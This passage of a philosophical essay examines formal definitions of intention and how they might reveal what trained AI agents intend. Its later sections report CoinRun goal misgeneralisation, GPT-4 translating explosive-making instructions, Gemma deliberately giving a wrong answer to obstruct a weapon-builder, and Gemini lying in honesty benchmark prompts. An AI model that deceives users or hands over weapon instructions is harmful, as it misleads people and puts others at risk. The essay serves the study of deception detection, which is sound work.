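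This reply assumes that the estimate of harm is accurate. If the estimate misses some way of damaging the car, the second Bob has a reason to find and use it. The first Bob has no such reason, so the same error is much less dangerous in his case. Even someone who wants to constrain only harm would therefore want to know which kind of agent they have.

Richens and colleagues also appeal to an agent's reasons when they choose between two formulas for harm. They compare two cases with identical causal models. In one, a thief steals $1 from a man who has $2, just before a better thief would have taken both. In the other, a captive is about to die by torture, and a distant shooter who can't save him kills him painlessly first. With doing nothing as the default, the basic formula implies that neither the thief nor the shooter did harm, because each victim would otherwise have fared worse. The path-specific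 formula, which ignores the effect on the second thief and on the torturer, implies that both did harm. Richens and colleagues want to say that the thief harmed his victim and the shooter did not, so they use the path-specific formula for the thief and the basic one for the shooter. They justify the choice by saying that the shooter fired in order to prevent the torture, which is a claim about what he intended.

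## Cases in which the definitions give doubtful verdicts

If judgements about harm sometimes rely on what an agent intended, it matters how far we can trust the definitions of intention. Four cases raise doubts about them. In the first three, chance plays no part and, at first, the agent's only alternative is to do nothing. The definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Ward and colleagues then amount to the same test, because there is only one setting in which an outcome can be guaranteed.

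### The loop and the problem of closeness

In the loop version of the trolley problem, the five survive only because the man on the side track stops the trolley. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model this with separate variables for the hit and the death. Let A be 1 if the agent pulls the lever. Then

- H = A (the trolley hits the man),
- D = H (he dies),
- S = H (the trolley stops in time), and
- U = −D − 5(1 − S), which is minus the number of deaths.

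Pulling the lever is worth −1. This is what doing nothing is worth:

| Guaranteed | What happens | Utility of doing nothing | At least −1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The five die | −5 | No |
| H: the hit | The man dies and the trolley stops | −1 | Yes |
| D: the death | The man and the five die | −6 | No |
| S: the trolley stops | Nobody dies | 0 | Yes |

The agent intends to hit the man and to save the five, but it does not intend to kill him. Removing H from the model makes D = A and S = D. Guaranteeing the death then stops the trolley, so doing nothing is worth −1. The agent now intends the man's death, although its desires and the events on the track are the same in both models.

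Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan 1994) discusses Jonathan Bennett's version, in which a terror bomber needs civilians to *appear* dead until the enemy surrenders. His plan would work just as well if they hid in deep shelters and came out unharmed afterwards, so perhaps he doesn't intend their deaths. Very few plans strictly require anyone to die, and McMahan worries that if agents intend only what their plans strictly require, the doctrine of double effect will forbid almost nothing.

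A causal model resolves some of these cases. Suppose a surrender is worth 100 to the bomber, the deaths are worth −10 and the raid itself is worth −1, so bombing is worth 89. If the enemy government counts bodies, the deaths cause the appearance of death, which causes the surrender. If the deaths were guaranteed, staying at base would be worth 90, which is more than bombing, so he intends them. If the government instead relies on photographs of flattened streets, the explosion causes the deaths and the appearance of death separately. Staying at base with the deaths guaranteed would then be worth −10, so he doesn't intend them. Closeness remains a problem when the harm branches off from the causal path to the goal, as the man's death does in the loop case.

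Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest choosing the variables according to what the agent can imagine, so the model without H suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. But almost anyone can imagine a man surviving a collision, so that model would suit few agents. The suggestion also implies that, of two people who pull the lever for the same reason, only the one who cannot imagine the man surviving intends to kill.

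We could instead merge any outcomes that none of the agent's actions can separate. In the loop case, this merges the hit with the death, so the agent intends to kill. However, the agent in the standard trolley problem can't separate the rescue of the five from the death of the one either. If we merge these into a single variable M, the agent's utility is −5 + 4M. Guaranteeing M makes doing nothing worth −1, the same as pulling the lever, so the agent intends both the rescue and the death. Bob would likewise intend to destroy Alice's car. This rule makes every side effect that is certain to occur an intended outcome, which leaves no distinction for the doctrine of double effect to draw. If we also consider what other people could do, the hit and the death can be separated again, because a surgeon at the trackside might have saved the man.

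Philippa Foot answered that some effects are so close to what an agent intends that we must treat them as intended too. On this view, the bomber can't intend only to make people appear dead, because killing them is too close to that. McMahan replies with a case of self-defence in which the only way to stop an attacker is to use a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that the defender intends to incapacitate the attacker and merely foresees his death. But if Foot's answer applies to the bomber, it presumably applies to the defender too, because killing someone is also very close to incapacitating him with a flame-thrower.

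Logicians respond by treating close outcomes as distinct. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that someone who intends one thing need not intend another that they know to be equivalent to it. In the loop, the agent knows that H and D have the same value whatever it does. Merging them therefore assumes that an agent that intends one must also intend the other, which the paper rejects.

Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, would settle the matter by our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. On that understanding, running a man over with a trolley presumably counts as killing him. I suspect a jury would reason this way, and a modeller could too. But research by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. Someone who diverts a trolley onto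 a workman may seem to intend his death if the aim is to spare a rare wildflower, but not if it is to save five people. If our disapproval determines which variables we merge, it would be circular to cite the model as grounds for disapproval. According to the encyclopedia, no clear resolution of the problem has emerged.

Warren Quinn proposed changing the moral rule instead. His version of the doctrine of double effect is stricter about "direct agency", in which the agent harms someone by deliberately involving them in something to further its purpose. The agent need not intend the harm. This rule would suit a causal model, because we would only have to check whether the agent intends some effect on a person and whether that effect leads to harm. Pulling the lever in the loop case counts as direct agency whether or not the model has a separate variable for the trolley hitting the person.

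Direct agency includes some innocent acts. In one of McMahan's examples, a man asks his rich uncle to go out in the rain and roll up the nephew's car windows, and the uncle is killed by lightning, a one-in-a-million chance. The nephew counts as a direct agent because he deliberately involved his uncle, who died as a result, just like a nephew who sends his uncle out *hoping* for lightning. Quinn restricts his rule to acts that would violate a right whatever the intention, but McMahan points out that the rule then applies to neither nephew. The utility-based definitions distinguish them, because only the second nephew would lose his reason to send his uncle outside if the lightning strike were guaranteed anyway.

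### The student who wants a job

In the loop, adding a variable removed an intention. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, adding one restores an intention that should have been there all along. A student studies (A = 1) to get good grades, which will get her a job:

- G = A (good grades),
- J = G (a job), and
- U = 10G + 10J − A.

Suppose a student values good grades and a job at 10 each, and the effort of studying subtracts 1. Studying, which leads to both, is worth 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10. Guaranteeing both also gives 20, but that set isn't minimal because guaranteeing the grades is enough. By this definition, she intends to get good grades but doesn't intend to get a job, although she wants both equally.

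Making the job more valuable to the student does not change the verdict. Suppose the grades are worth g to her, the job is worth v, and the effort of studying subtracts c. Studying is then worth g + v − c, and not studying with the job guaranteed is worth v. The job therefore passes the test only if g is no greater than c, whatever v is. If she values the job at 1,000 and the grades at 2, and the effort subtracts 1, she does not intend to get the job under this test. If she did not value grades in themselves, she would intend both, the grades as a means and the job as an end.

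Ward and colleagues' definition has the same problem, because it also requires minimal sets. They present it as capturing the means to an agent's ends, but in this case it includes the means and leaves out one of the ends.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix the problem by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, P = G, and giving it the value the grades had, so U = 10P + 10J − A. Guaranteeing P alone or J alone makes not studying worth 10, and guaranteeing both makes it worth 20. The pair is minimal, so she intends to get the job. She also still intends to get good grades, because guaranteeing them is enough on its own.

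But this repair changes the example, because it works only if the student cares about grades solely for how they make her feel. Suppose she values the sense of accomplishment at 7 and the grades themselves at 3. Guaranteeing accomplishment and the job now makes not studying worth 17, which is less than 19, so the job again doesn't count as intended.

A less intrusive repair leaves what the student cares about unchanged. Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't rule out guaranteeing utility variables, so we can give her one for grades, worth 10G, and another for the job, worth 10J. If we guarantee both the job and the 10 units for grades (without the grades themselves), not studying is worth 20. Neither guarantee is enough alone, so she intends to get the job. The robot example of Hammond and colleagues is a precedent, since its only minimal set contained the robot's own utility.

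I think this is the best reply, but it requires us to divide the agent's utility into parts. If the model has a single variable for total utility, that variable is enough by itself, and the job is still left out. A person can often tell us which things they value separately, but a learned reward function may supply only the total.

### A harm that the agent welcomes

In the Louis's bomb example, the risk of jail could determine whether he intended a death that he wanted. An invented example shows the whole pattern. A factory owner is considering a night shift that would bring him a profit worth 10. The noise would also keep a rival awake, which the owner would enjoy and value at 1. If running the shift costs c, then X = A (profit), Y = A (the rival lies awake) and U = 10X + Y − cA. Running the shift is worth 11 − c.

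Without the shift, a guaranteed profit is worth 10, which is at least 11 − c if c is 1 or more. A guaranteed sleepless rival is worth 1, which is at least 11 − c if c is 10 or more. Together they are worth 11, which is always at least 11 − c.

| Cost of the shift | Minimal sets | Does he intend to keep his rival awake? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Profit and rival together | Yes |
| From 1 to just under 10 | Profit | No |
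| From 10 to just under 11 | Profit; rival | Yes |

At a cost of 11 or more, the shift is no better than doing nothing, so he intends nothing by running it.

This makes some sense. At a cost below 1, he would run the shift just to annoy his rival. At 10 or above, the profit alone would not be a good enough reason. In between, only the profit is enough by itself. But as with Louis, it is odd that a rise in the price of electricity could stop him intending the harm.

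A defender of the definitions can reply that they describe an agent's reasons for acting, and that people are often glad of things they did not act to bring about. We can test whether the owner is malicious by offering him a quiet machine at the same price. Suppose the shift costs 5 and is worth 6 to him with the noisy machine but only 5 with the quiet one. If his rival were certain to lie awake anyway, the shift would also be worth 6 with the quiet machine. When the quiet machine is included in the reference set, he therefore counts as intending to keep his rival awake. This reply is convincing, but it relies on the analyst to think of the right alternative.

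The philosopher Frances Kamm similarly distinguishes between doing something *in order that* an effect will occur and doing it *because* the effect will occur. Liao (2008) describes her main example in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*. We want to give a party for fun, but not if we'd have to clean up alone. We expect our friends to feel indebted and help with the mess, so we give the party. According to Kamm, we give it because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted. She concludes that we can't identify an agent's intentions by asking whether it would still act if the effect would not occur.

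The causal definitions give the same verdict as she does on her example. Suppose the fun is worth 10, cleaning up alone −15 and the effort of organising −1. With help, the party is worth 9. If our friends were certain to feel indebted even without a party, staying in would still be worth 0, because there would be no mess for them to clean up, so we would still hold the party. Only the fun passes the test. Ashton's modified test makes outcomes impossible instead of guaranteeing them. If our friends could not feel indebted, the party would be worth −6 and we would cancel it, so this test would imply that we intend their indebtedness.

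At a cost of 10.5, the factory owner also acts only because a certain effect will occur, but the definitions imply that he intends it. This is because a sleepless rival would please him even without a night shift, while indebted friends are useful to us only if there is a mess. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) follows Kamm in separating effects that an agent intends from effects that merely motivate it. On its strict definition, an agent intends only its ends and whatever it believes to be in the causal sequence that leads to them. Whether the owner intends the harm then depends on whether an effect is an end if he enjoys it and needs it to make the action worthwhile. The causal definitions have no separate category for such an effect.

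### Kamm's account of the loop

Kamm developed her distinction partly to deal with the loop case, which Judith Jarvis Thomson had used against the doctrine of double effect. Thomson thought it permissible to pull the lever, although the agent seems to intend the hit, and asked what difference an extra bit of track could make. Kamm denies that the agent intends the hit. In her view, pulling the lever removes a threat to the five from the front and creates a new one from behind. The man's body removes the second threat, just as our friends' help removes the mess.

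We can model this by replacing S = H with S = A·H, so that the trolley stops in time only if the agent has diverted it *and* it hits the man. The outcomes of pulling the lever and of not pulling it stay the same. But if the hit is guaranteed and the agent does nothing, the trolley now stays on the main track and all six people die. Doing nothing is worth −6, so the agent does not intend even to hit the man.

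The right equation depends on which impossible world we have in mind. If "the hit is guaranteed" means that this trolley rolls onto the side track by itself, then S = H. If it means that something else strikes the man, then S = A·H. So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's verdict on the loop depends on the form of this equation as well as on the choice of variables.

Liao objects that nobody aims to save the five only from a trolley in front, since one from behind would kill them just as surely. This is a good objection to Kamm's explanation, but it does not affect the calculation, which counts a death the same from either direction. The calculation does show a gap in the definitions, which can fail to count a means as intended if it helps only in combination with the action. Suppose a robber fills a bank with gas, which kills the guard and so lets him reach the safe. If the guard were certain to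 die anyway, the robber would still get no money by staying at home, so under the definitions he does not intend the death relative to staying at home.

A better reference set fixes this. If it includes entering the bank without gas, the robber would prefer that option were the guard certain to die, so he does intend the death. In the loop case, the corresponding alternative is to pull the lever and shout to the man to jump clear. The trolley then comes round and kills the five, which is worth −5. If the hit were guaranteed, shouting would be worth −1, the same as pulling the lever silently, so the agent intends the hit, though only by a tie. Kamm would probably accept this verdict, since Liao reports that she thinks someone who has an opportunity to save the man and doesn't take it would be intending the hit.

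Kamm also argues that the agent need not be willing to give the trolley an extra push if it would otherwise jump over the man. An agent whose utility is minus the number of deaths would push, because it would get −1 instead of −5. So Kamm's agent must care about something other than the number of deaths. Liao doubts that unwillingness to take further steps shows much about intention. Someone who passes his enemy a tray of nuts, knowing the enemy is deadly allergic to them, can intend to kill him even if he wouldn't try again.

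### A killer with a backup

The last case comes from Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith. If Jones doesn't poison Smith, Black will persuade him to shoot Smith instead. Jones does poison Smith, so Black never has to act. Let P be 1 if Jones uses the poison. Then

- B = 1 − P (Black persuades Jones),
- T = B (Jones shoots Smith), and
- D = 1 if either P or T is 1 (Smith dies).

Suppose that Smith's death is worth 10 to Jones, that neither method has any disadvantage for him, and that he is certain about Black. Poisoning Smith and not poisoning him are then both worth 10 to Jones. Not poisoning Smith is already as good without guaranteeing any outcome, so Jones intends nothing under either definition. This is an instance of Ward and colleagues' Corollary 8, since Smith dies under every policy. Yet Jones poisoned Smith intentionally, the poison killed Smith, and Jones wanted him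 dead.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead say that if Black is certain to succeed, Jones has no blameworthiness for Smith's death, "although he intends to kill him". Their own definition does not support this if Jones is the one who is certain. But they allow blame to depend on probabilities other than the agent's own, and in many versions of the story Jones has never heard of Black. Their remark then holds if we judge Jones's intention by his own probabilities and his blame by those of someone who knows about Black, though few people would want to call him blameless.

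If Jones thinks Black would succeed with probability p, not poisoning Smith is worth 10p. It would be worth 10 if the death were guaranteed, so under the 2018 definition Jones intends the death whenever p is less than 1. His blameworthiness, calculated from the same probabilities, is 1 − p. It therefore falls gradually to 0 as p rises, whereas his intention does not change until p reaches 1, when he no longer intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar example, in which an army stands ready to install its preferred candidate, and say that one could not reasonably be certain the army would succeed. If no backup is ever certain to succeed, the 2018 definition gives the sensible verdict in practice.

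The same reply does not save Ward and colleagues' definition. Suppose Jones thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that Black is waiting to persuade him. Not poisoning Smith would be worth 10 even if Smith's death were guaranteed only in the settings without Black, so the minimal set leaves out the settings with Black. If Black is in fact there, the definition implies that Jones did not intentionally cause the death. Yet his poison killed Smith, and he acted with the same beliefs and hatred as he would have in any other setting.

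Ward and colleagues exclude such settings so that their spy is not credited when a submarine wanders into the minefield by itself. But the spy's signal had no effect, whereas Jones's poison killed Smith. Their definition treats these cases alike because it compares each outcome with what would have happened under the alternative policy. We can still point to the settings without Black and say that Jones chose the poison in order to kill Smith, just as a court could describe a failed attempt. But under Definition 6, we can't say that he intentionally caused the death that occurred.

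The verdict also depends on whether Jones minds using a gun. He intends Smith's death if he does, but not if he is indifferent. A Jones who minds is like the Bob who would hate Carol to light the fire. He wants Smith dead without a shooting, so he would lose his reason to use the poison only if both the death and the absence of a shooting were guaranteed.

One can defend the original verdict by arguing that someone who brings about a death they knew was certain anyway presumably wants something else. A soldier in a firing squad who knows that the others will shoot may fire only to obey orders, and he doesn't seem to act in order to bring about the prisoner's death. The defence is less attractive for two hired killers, each of whom knows that the other will shoot if he doesn't, because it implies that each intends to earn his fee and neither intends the death.

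Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face a similar problem in assigning blame in a fishery where each fisherman expects the others to overfish whatever he does. They suggest also treating the group as a single agent. As a pair, the killers could have let their victim live. They would have had no reason to shoot him if he had been certain to die anyway and they would still have been paid. The pair therefore intends the death if the fees depend on it. Ashton's definition of oblique intent gives the expected answer for each killer individually, because he directly intends to earn his fee and knows that his victim will die.

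## Whether behaviour can show what a trained agent intends

So far, we have judged what an agent intends from utilities we stipulated, such as the value of 100 that Bob places on the payout. A trained neural network doesn't come with a stipulated utility function. Its designers know what they rewarded in training, but the network may have learned to pursue something else that usually accompanied the reward. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition of intention, based on the agent's behaviour instead of its utilities. It tests whether the agent would still act the same way if the outcome were guaranteed.

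### Watching for a change of policy

The definition represents an agent by a *policy oracle*, a function that gives the policy the agent would follow under any intervention on its environment. Let π be its policy when nobody intervenes. The agent *behaviourally intends* to cause the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if there is a set of variables Y that contains O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y, such that

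1. e is among the settings chosen for every variable in O,
2. the agent would abandon π if we fixed each variable in Y, in its own settings, at the value it has under π, and
3. no smaller choice of variables or settings would make the agent abandon π.

This replaces the comparison of utilities in Definition 6 with an observed change in policy. It has no reference set because the agent chooses its own alternative.

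Without using any numbers, the definition gives the familiar verdict that Bob intends the payout and the fire but not the destruction of Alice's car. He would stay indoors if he learned that the payout or the fire was coming anyway, but he would still go out if he learned that the car would be destroyed anyway.

That Bob has to *learn* these things matters for trained systems, because a network with fixed weights can respond to an intervention only if it can observe that intervention. We could instead retrain the network in the altered environment, but that would show what the training process tends to produce rather than what the original network was trying to do.

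### When the two definitions agree

Theorem 14 of Ward and colleagues states that behavioural intention coincides with the utility-based kind under two assumptions:

1. The agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention.
2. It follows one policy rather than another only if that policy has strictly higher expected utility.

The proof starts from the fact that fixing outcomes at the values they have under π makes no difference to an agent that keeps following π, so π is worth the same as before. If a robustly optimal agent switches to another policy, that policy must now be at least as good as π, which is the inequality in Definition 6. If fixing the outcomes makes some alternative better than π, the agent must switch. If it only makes the alternative equally good, optimality doesn't determine whether the agent switches, and the proof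 needs the second assumption.

The second assumption can't hold literally when two policies tie for best, because the agent could then follow neither. The proof uses a weaker version, in which the agent has a default policy and departs from it only to gain something. Bob's default is to stay indoors, but the video recommender has no obvious default. If the user were certain to watch, every video would be worth 1 to the program, and a program that had always shown addictive videos would probably go on showing them. The behavioural test would then imply that the program never intended the user to watch. An experimenter could prevent this by subtracting 0.01 from the program's utility for each video it shows, and nothing when it shows none. An optimal program would then show nothing if the user were certain to watch. The effort of lighting the fire has the same effect in Bob's case.

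Even when both assumptions hold, the definitions can disagree if the agent has several alternatives. Suppose Daniel the philanthropist could instead choose the second programme or do nothing. He switches to the second programme if we guarantee the schools, but changes nothing if we guarantee the clinics. Guaranteeing both also makes him switch, but guaranteeing the schools is enough, so he behaviourally intends only the schools. Definition 6, with minimality judged one alternative at a time, implies that he intends both. The two definitions differ on minimality, which the published proof of Theorem 14 doesn't check.

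If we withdraw the second programme and run the test again, we get the other verdict, because Daniel now gives up his programme only if both schools and clinics are guaranteed. The options an experimenter leaves open to the agent therefore serve as the reference set, and choosing them is just as difficult.

The theorem also assumes that the experimenter and the agent share a causal model. We intervene on the real world, but the agent responds according to its beliefs about the world. Ward and colleagues support this assumption by citing Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed in 2024 that an agent that adapts nearly optimally to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. One can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. In 2025, Richens, Everitt and two colleagues also proved that if an agent can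 reach many different goals requiring several steps, its policy must contain a model that predicts the effects of its actions.

Both results rely on an agent's competence to show that it has a model of the world, so they provide little assurance about a program that does well only in conditions like those of its training. Knowing that an agent has an accurate model also isn't enough to tell what it wants, since an arsonist and a firefighter may both know exactly how fire spreads.

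### A coin at the end of the level

Ward and colleagues' first application is to agents that other researchers trained in 2022 to play CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left end of a level and must collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin is normally at the right end, so an agent whose goal is the coin behaves the same as one whose goal is to reach the end.

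The experimenters separated the two goals by moving the coin. An agent trained only on normal levels ignored the coin and kept running to the right, even when the coin was directly in front of it at the start. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many places, went to the coin wherever it was, and no longer travelled to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second agent had intended to get the coin.

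They note that the test on the first agent is incomplete, because it shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself to run to the right. An agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level might also keep running after getting the coin, just as Louis would still plant his bomb for Sibella's sake if Rufus were certain to die. Ruling this out would require guaranteeing every combination of outcomes, which is infeasible.

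In this case, though, we learn more by moving the coin than we would by guaranteeing it. An agent that valued the coin at all should have gone a little out of its way for it, and this one didn't. The two experiments differ because the agent still has to pick up a moved coin. Moving a goal tests whether the agent's behaviour follows it, while granting the goal tests whether the agent's effort stops. Definition 13, the behavioural definition, describes only the experiment of granting the goal.

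Theorem 14 could apply even to an agent that failed by its designers' standards, such as the one trained on normal levels. That agent was far from optimal at collecting coins, but the theorem requires only that its behaviour be robustly optimal for *some* utility function. An obvious candidate is one that rewards reaching the right-hand end. We could test this by starting the agent there and seeing whether it stays there.

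### How close an agent comes to making something happen

The behavioural definition gives a yes-or-no answer and relies on the agent adapting optimally. The method in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* gives a score instead. It assumes that we can describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For each state s, a program calculates three probabilities of eventually reaching the outcome in question:

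- Pmax(s), if the agent used the policy most likely to reach it,
- Pmin(s), if it used the policy least likely to reach it, and
- P(s), if it uses its actual policy.

The *scope of agency* measures how much the agent could influence the outcome, and the *intention quotient* measures how close it came to making the outcome as likely as possible:

agency(s) = Pmax(s) − Pmin(s)

quotient(s) = (P(s) − Pmin(s)) / (Pmax(s) − Pmin(s))

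For a sequence of states, the agency is the ordinary average of the agencies in each state. The quotient is an average weighted by agency, so states in which the agent had little influence count less. Suppose a driver could at one moment make the probability of a collision as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and his action makes it 0.7. His agency is 0.8 and his quotient is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A second later, nothing he can do will bring the probability below 0.90 or above 0.95, and he brakes as hard as possible. His agency is now 0.05 and his quotient is 0. The weighted average is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.85, so braking this late lowers his quotient only from 0.75 to about 0.71.

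The analyst then sets thresholds. In the published example, if average agency is at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence that the agent acted intentionally, and a quotient of at most 0.25 counts as evidence that it did not. Any other result is inconclusive, so the program generates similar scenarios and adds them to the average.

In that example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing when the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states, and the car can brake, accelerate or coast. The comparison excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since nobody expects a car to drive like that.

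In the accident itself, the car's quotient was 0.73 but its agency was only 0.18. On a slippery road with a blocked view, a careful driver might have hit the pedestrian too. The program therefore varied how slippery the road was and where, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was in the way. It added scenarios in batches of five:

| Scenarios, including the accident | Intention quotient | Agency |
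|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

After 21 scenarios, there was evidence that the first driver intended to hit the pedestrian. A second driver's quotient settled at about 0.53, and the result was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios. A third driver's quotient was 0.14 after 26 scenarios, which counts as evidence that the driver did not intend to hit the pedestrian.

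In his 2025 thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Filip Cano Córdoba, who developed the method with seven colleagues, explains that he programmed the first of these drivers to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if the opportunity arose. The second was reckless and ignored the pedestrian, and the third was cautious. The scores match these designs, but none of the drivers was a trained network whose aims were unknown. He calls the thresholds reasonable but arbitrary and suggests adjusting them to the standard of proof, which is higher in a criminal trial than in a civil one. To validate the method properly, he would compare its scores with people's judgements of the drivers.

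The thesis also extends the method from sequences of events to any set of states, such as all those close to a collision. It defines an agent as committed to an outcome if, from some point on, the agent's quotient stays high for as long as the outcome is neither nearly impossible nor nearly assured. This definition is similar to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, but numerical.

### What the quotient leaves out

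The quotient works better for imperfect agents than the utility-based definitions do, but it is much worse at identifying side effects. In the example where Bob can't check the weather, lighting the fire gives Alice's car a 0.9 probability of burning, and staying indoors gives it a probability of 0. Bob's quotient for destroying the car is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, with an agency of 0.9. By the published thresholds, this is strong evidence that Bob intended to destroy the car, even though he doesn't care about it.

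Giving Bob more options helps reveal his intent, but not enough. If he can also push the car closer to the garage or move it to safety, he scores 1 if he needs the car to burn and 0 if he would regret its loss. But if he is indifferent, he won't bother to move the car, and he scores 0.9. The reckless driver got a middling score because ignoring the pedestrian made a collision only moderately likely. If indifference makes a harm very likely, the quotient can't be used to distinguish it from malice.

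Cano Córdoba proves that an agent's quotient for avoiding an outcome is 1 minus its quotient for reaching it. The scale therefore runs from trying to prevent the outcome to trying to bring it about, and an agent that is doing neither can have any score on it.

Another problem is that 20 of the 21 scenarios used to reach the verdict never happened. These added scenarios show what the driver would have done on a dry road with a clear view. Louis wanted to kill his uncle, but he ran him over by accident, without recognising him. He would also have scored highly in scenarios where he recognised his uncle, because he would have taken the chance to kill him. High scores in similar scenarios show that an agent is disposed to cause the harm, but they do not establish whether it was acting on that disposition at the time.

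The method also ignores what the agent believes. In one of Cano Córdoba's examples, a car misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and speeds up. Under the method, this is evidence that the car intends to speed in slow zones, even though it is trying to drive at the limit. He accepts this result because other road users face the same danger from this car as from one that speeds deliberately. This is a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible. But the two cars need different repairs, and the quotient doesn't show which repair a car needs.

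Finally, the method requires an accurate model of the environment and a policy defined on its states. To apply it to a neural network, someone would first have to translate the network's behaviour into such a policy, at least for the states that matter. This is conceivable for a driving program but much harder for a language model, whose inputs can include anything a person can type.

### Three conversations with GPT-4

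Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural definition on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023 and long since superseded. They edited its prompts, treating an added sentence as an intervention and a response with a different meaning as a change of policy. They present the results as demonstrations.

In one conversation, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 approved of the aspirin but cautioned him about allergies. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make him seek medical help.

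In another test, the instructions told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". Asked for breakfast suggestions, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that a banana was a good idea. If the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. In a further version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 worked towards "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey".

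In the last conversation, the user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making an explosive, and GPT-4 supplied it. When he added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Guaranteeing the outcome, that he would know how to make it, had changed GPT-4's behaviour, so by the definition GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues doubt this conclusion and offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was until the extra sentence named the explosive, in which case it resembles Louis, who didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the extra sentence may have shifted the balance between its aims of being helpful and avoiding harm. In that case, they think, it may have taught him intentionally.

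None of these conversations tests whether the definition excludes foreseen side effects, which is the difficult task for any definition of intention. The user saying "apple" is not a real control because GPT-4's hints were never going to cause it, so it was not an outcome of GPT-4's policy. A real control would be something the hints do cause, such as the user spending longer over breakfast. If GPT-4 kept hinting when a longer breakfast was guaranteed, the test would have correctly classified the longer breakfast as unintended.

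It can also be hard to tell whether a system has changed its policy. A thermostat stops heating if somebody else has already warmed the room, but it is still following the same rule. A language model with fixed weights also follows a single rule, which maps text to responses. If it answers differently when its input changes, we can describe this as a new policy or as the old policy applied to a new input, and nothing in the network makes either description better. Ward and colleagues say that it is unclear how far terms like "agent" and "policy" fit language models. They also accept that a very broad range of systems can have intentions under their definition, which they think is more appropriate for systems that we can better model as rational agents.

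### What else a changed prompt changes

The translation case is an instance of a general problem. If an agent stops acting once it is told that an outcome is guaranteed, we infer that it intended that outcome. But the sentence that conveys the guarantee may also change the agent's other beliefs or its goal. Suppose Bob puts away his matches after hearing that the insurer will pay him whatever happens. He may have wanted the money, but he may now suspect that the insurer is investigating him, or the word "insurer" may have reminded him that arson for money is fraud. His behaviour fits all three explanations, so it doesn't establish that he wanted the money.

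An experimenter can rule out some of these explanations with a control message that mentions the insurer but guarantees nothing. If Bob puts the matches away after that message too, the guarantee wasn't what stopped him. In the translation case, the user could name the explosive without claiming to know how to make it. A refusal would then suggest that the agent refuses because the explosive is named. But control messages carry implications of their own, so the experimenter would want to test many differently worded pairs of messages before trusting the result.

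Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it is harder to infer intentions from behaviour in language models than in animals. Whether a model is strategically deceiving someone depends on its beliefs and goals. They start from the idea that if we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can guess the third. With animals we can usually assume a desire, such as food or safety, and infer beliefs from actions. With a language model we are often unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, so we can't infer either from its actions alone. Its beliefs also change easily with the prompt, and it may treat a described situation as role-play.

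Smith and colleagues report several experiments on models from 2025. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and has a breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. Most of the models tested rated the MASK prompts as much less realistic than prompts from real users. When asked who was likely to have written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often said an AI safety researcher. If a model treats a test as fiction, a lie in the test may not be an attempt to deceive anyone.

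Other prompts seemed to alter what the model believed. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then kept this identity under questioning that would almost always have made it drop a MASK character. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen, a small change in wording, didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the original prompt may have changed what Gemini believed it was, in which case its false statements were honest mistakes.

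A third experiment gave the model a reason to answer wrongly. The user asked a multiple-choice question, said that a correct answer would help him build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing him. An agent that wanted him to believe the wrong answer would not have told him this. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model was trying to refuse while also obeying the formatting instruction. However, it may have wanted to deceive him and been unable to suppress its usual disclaimer.

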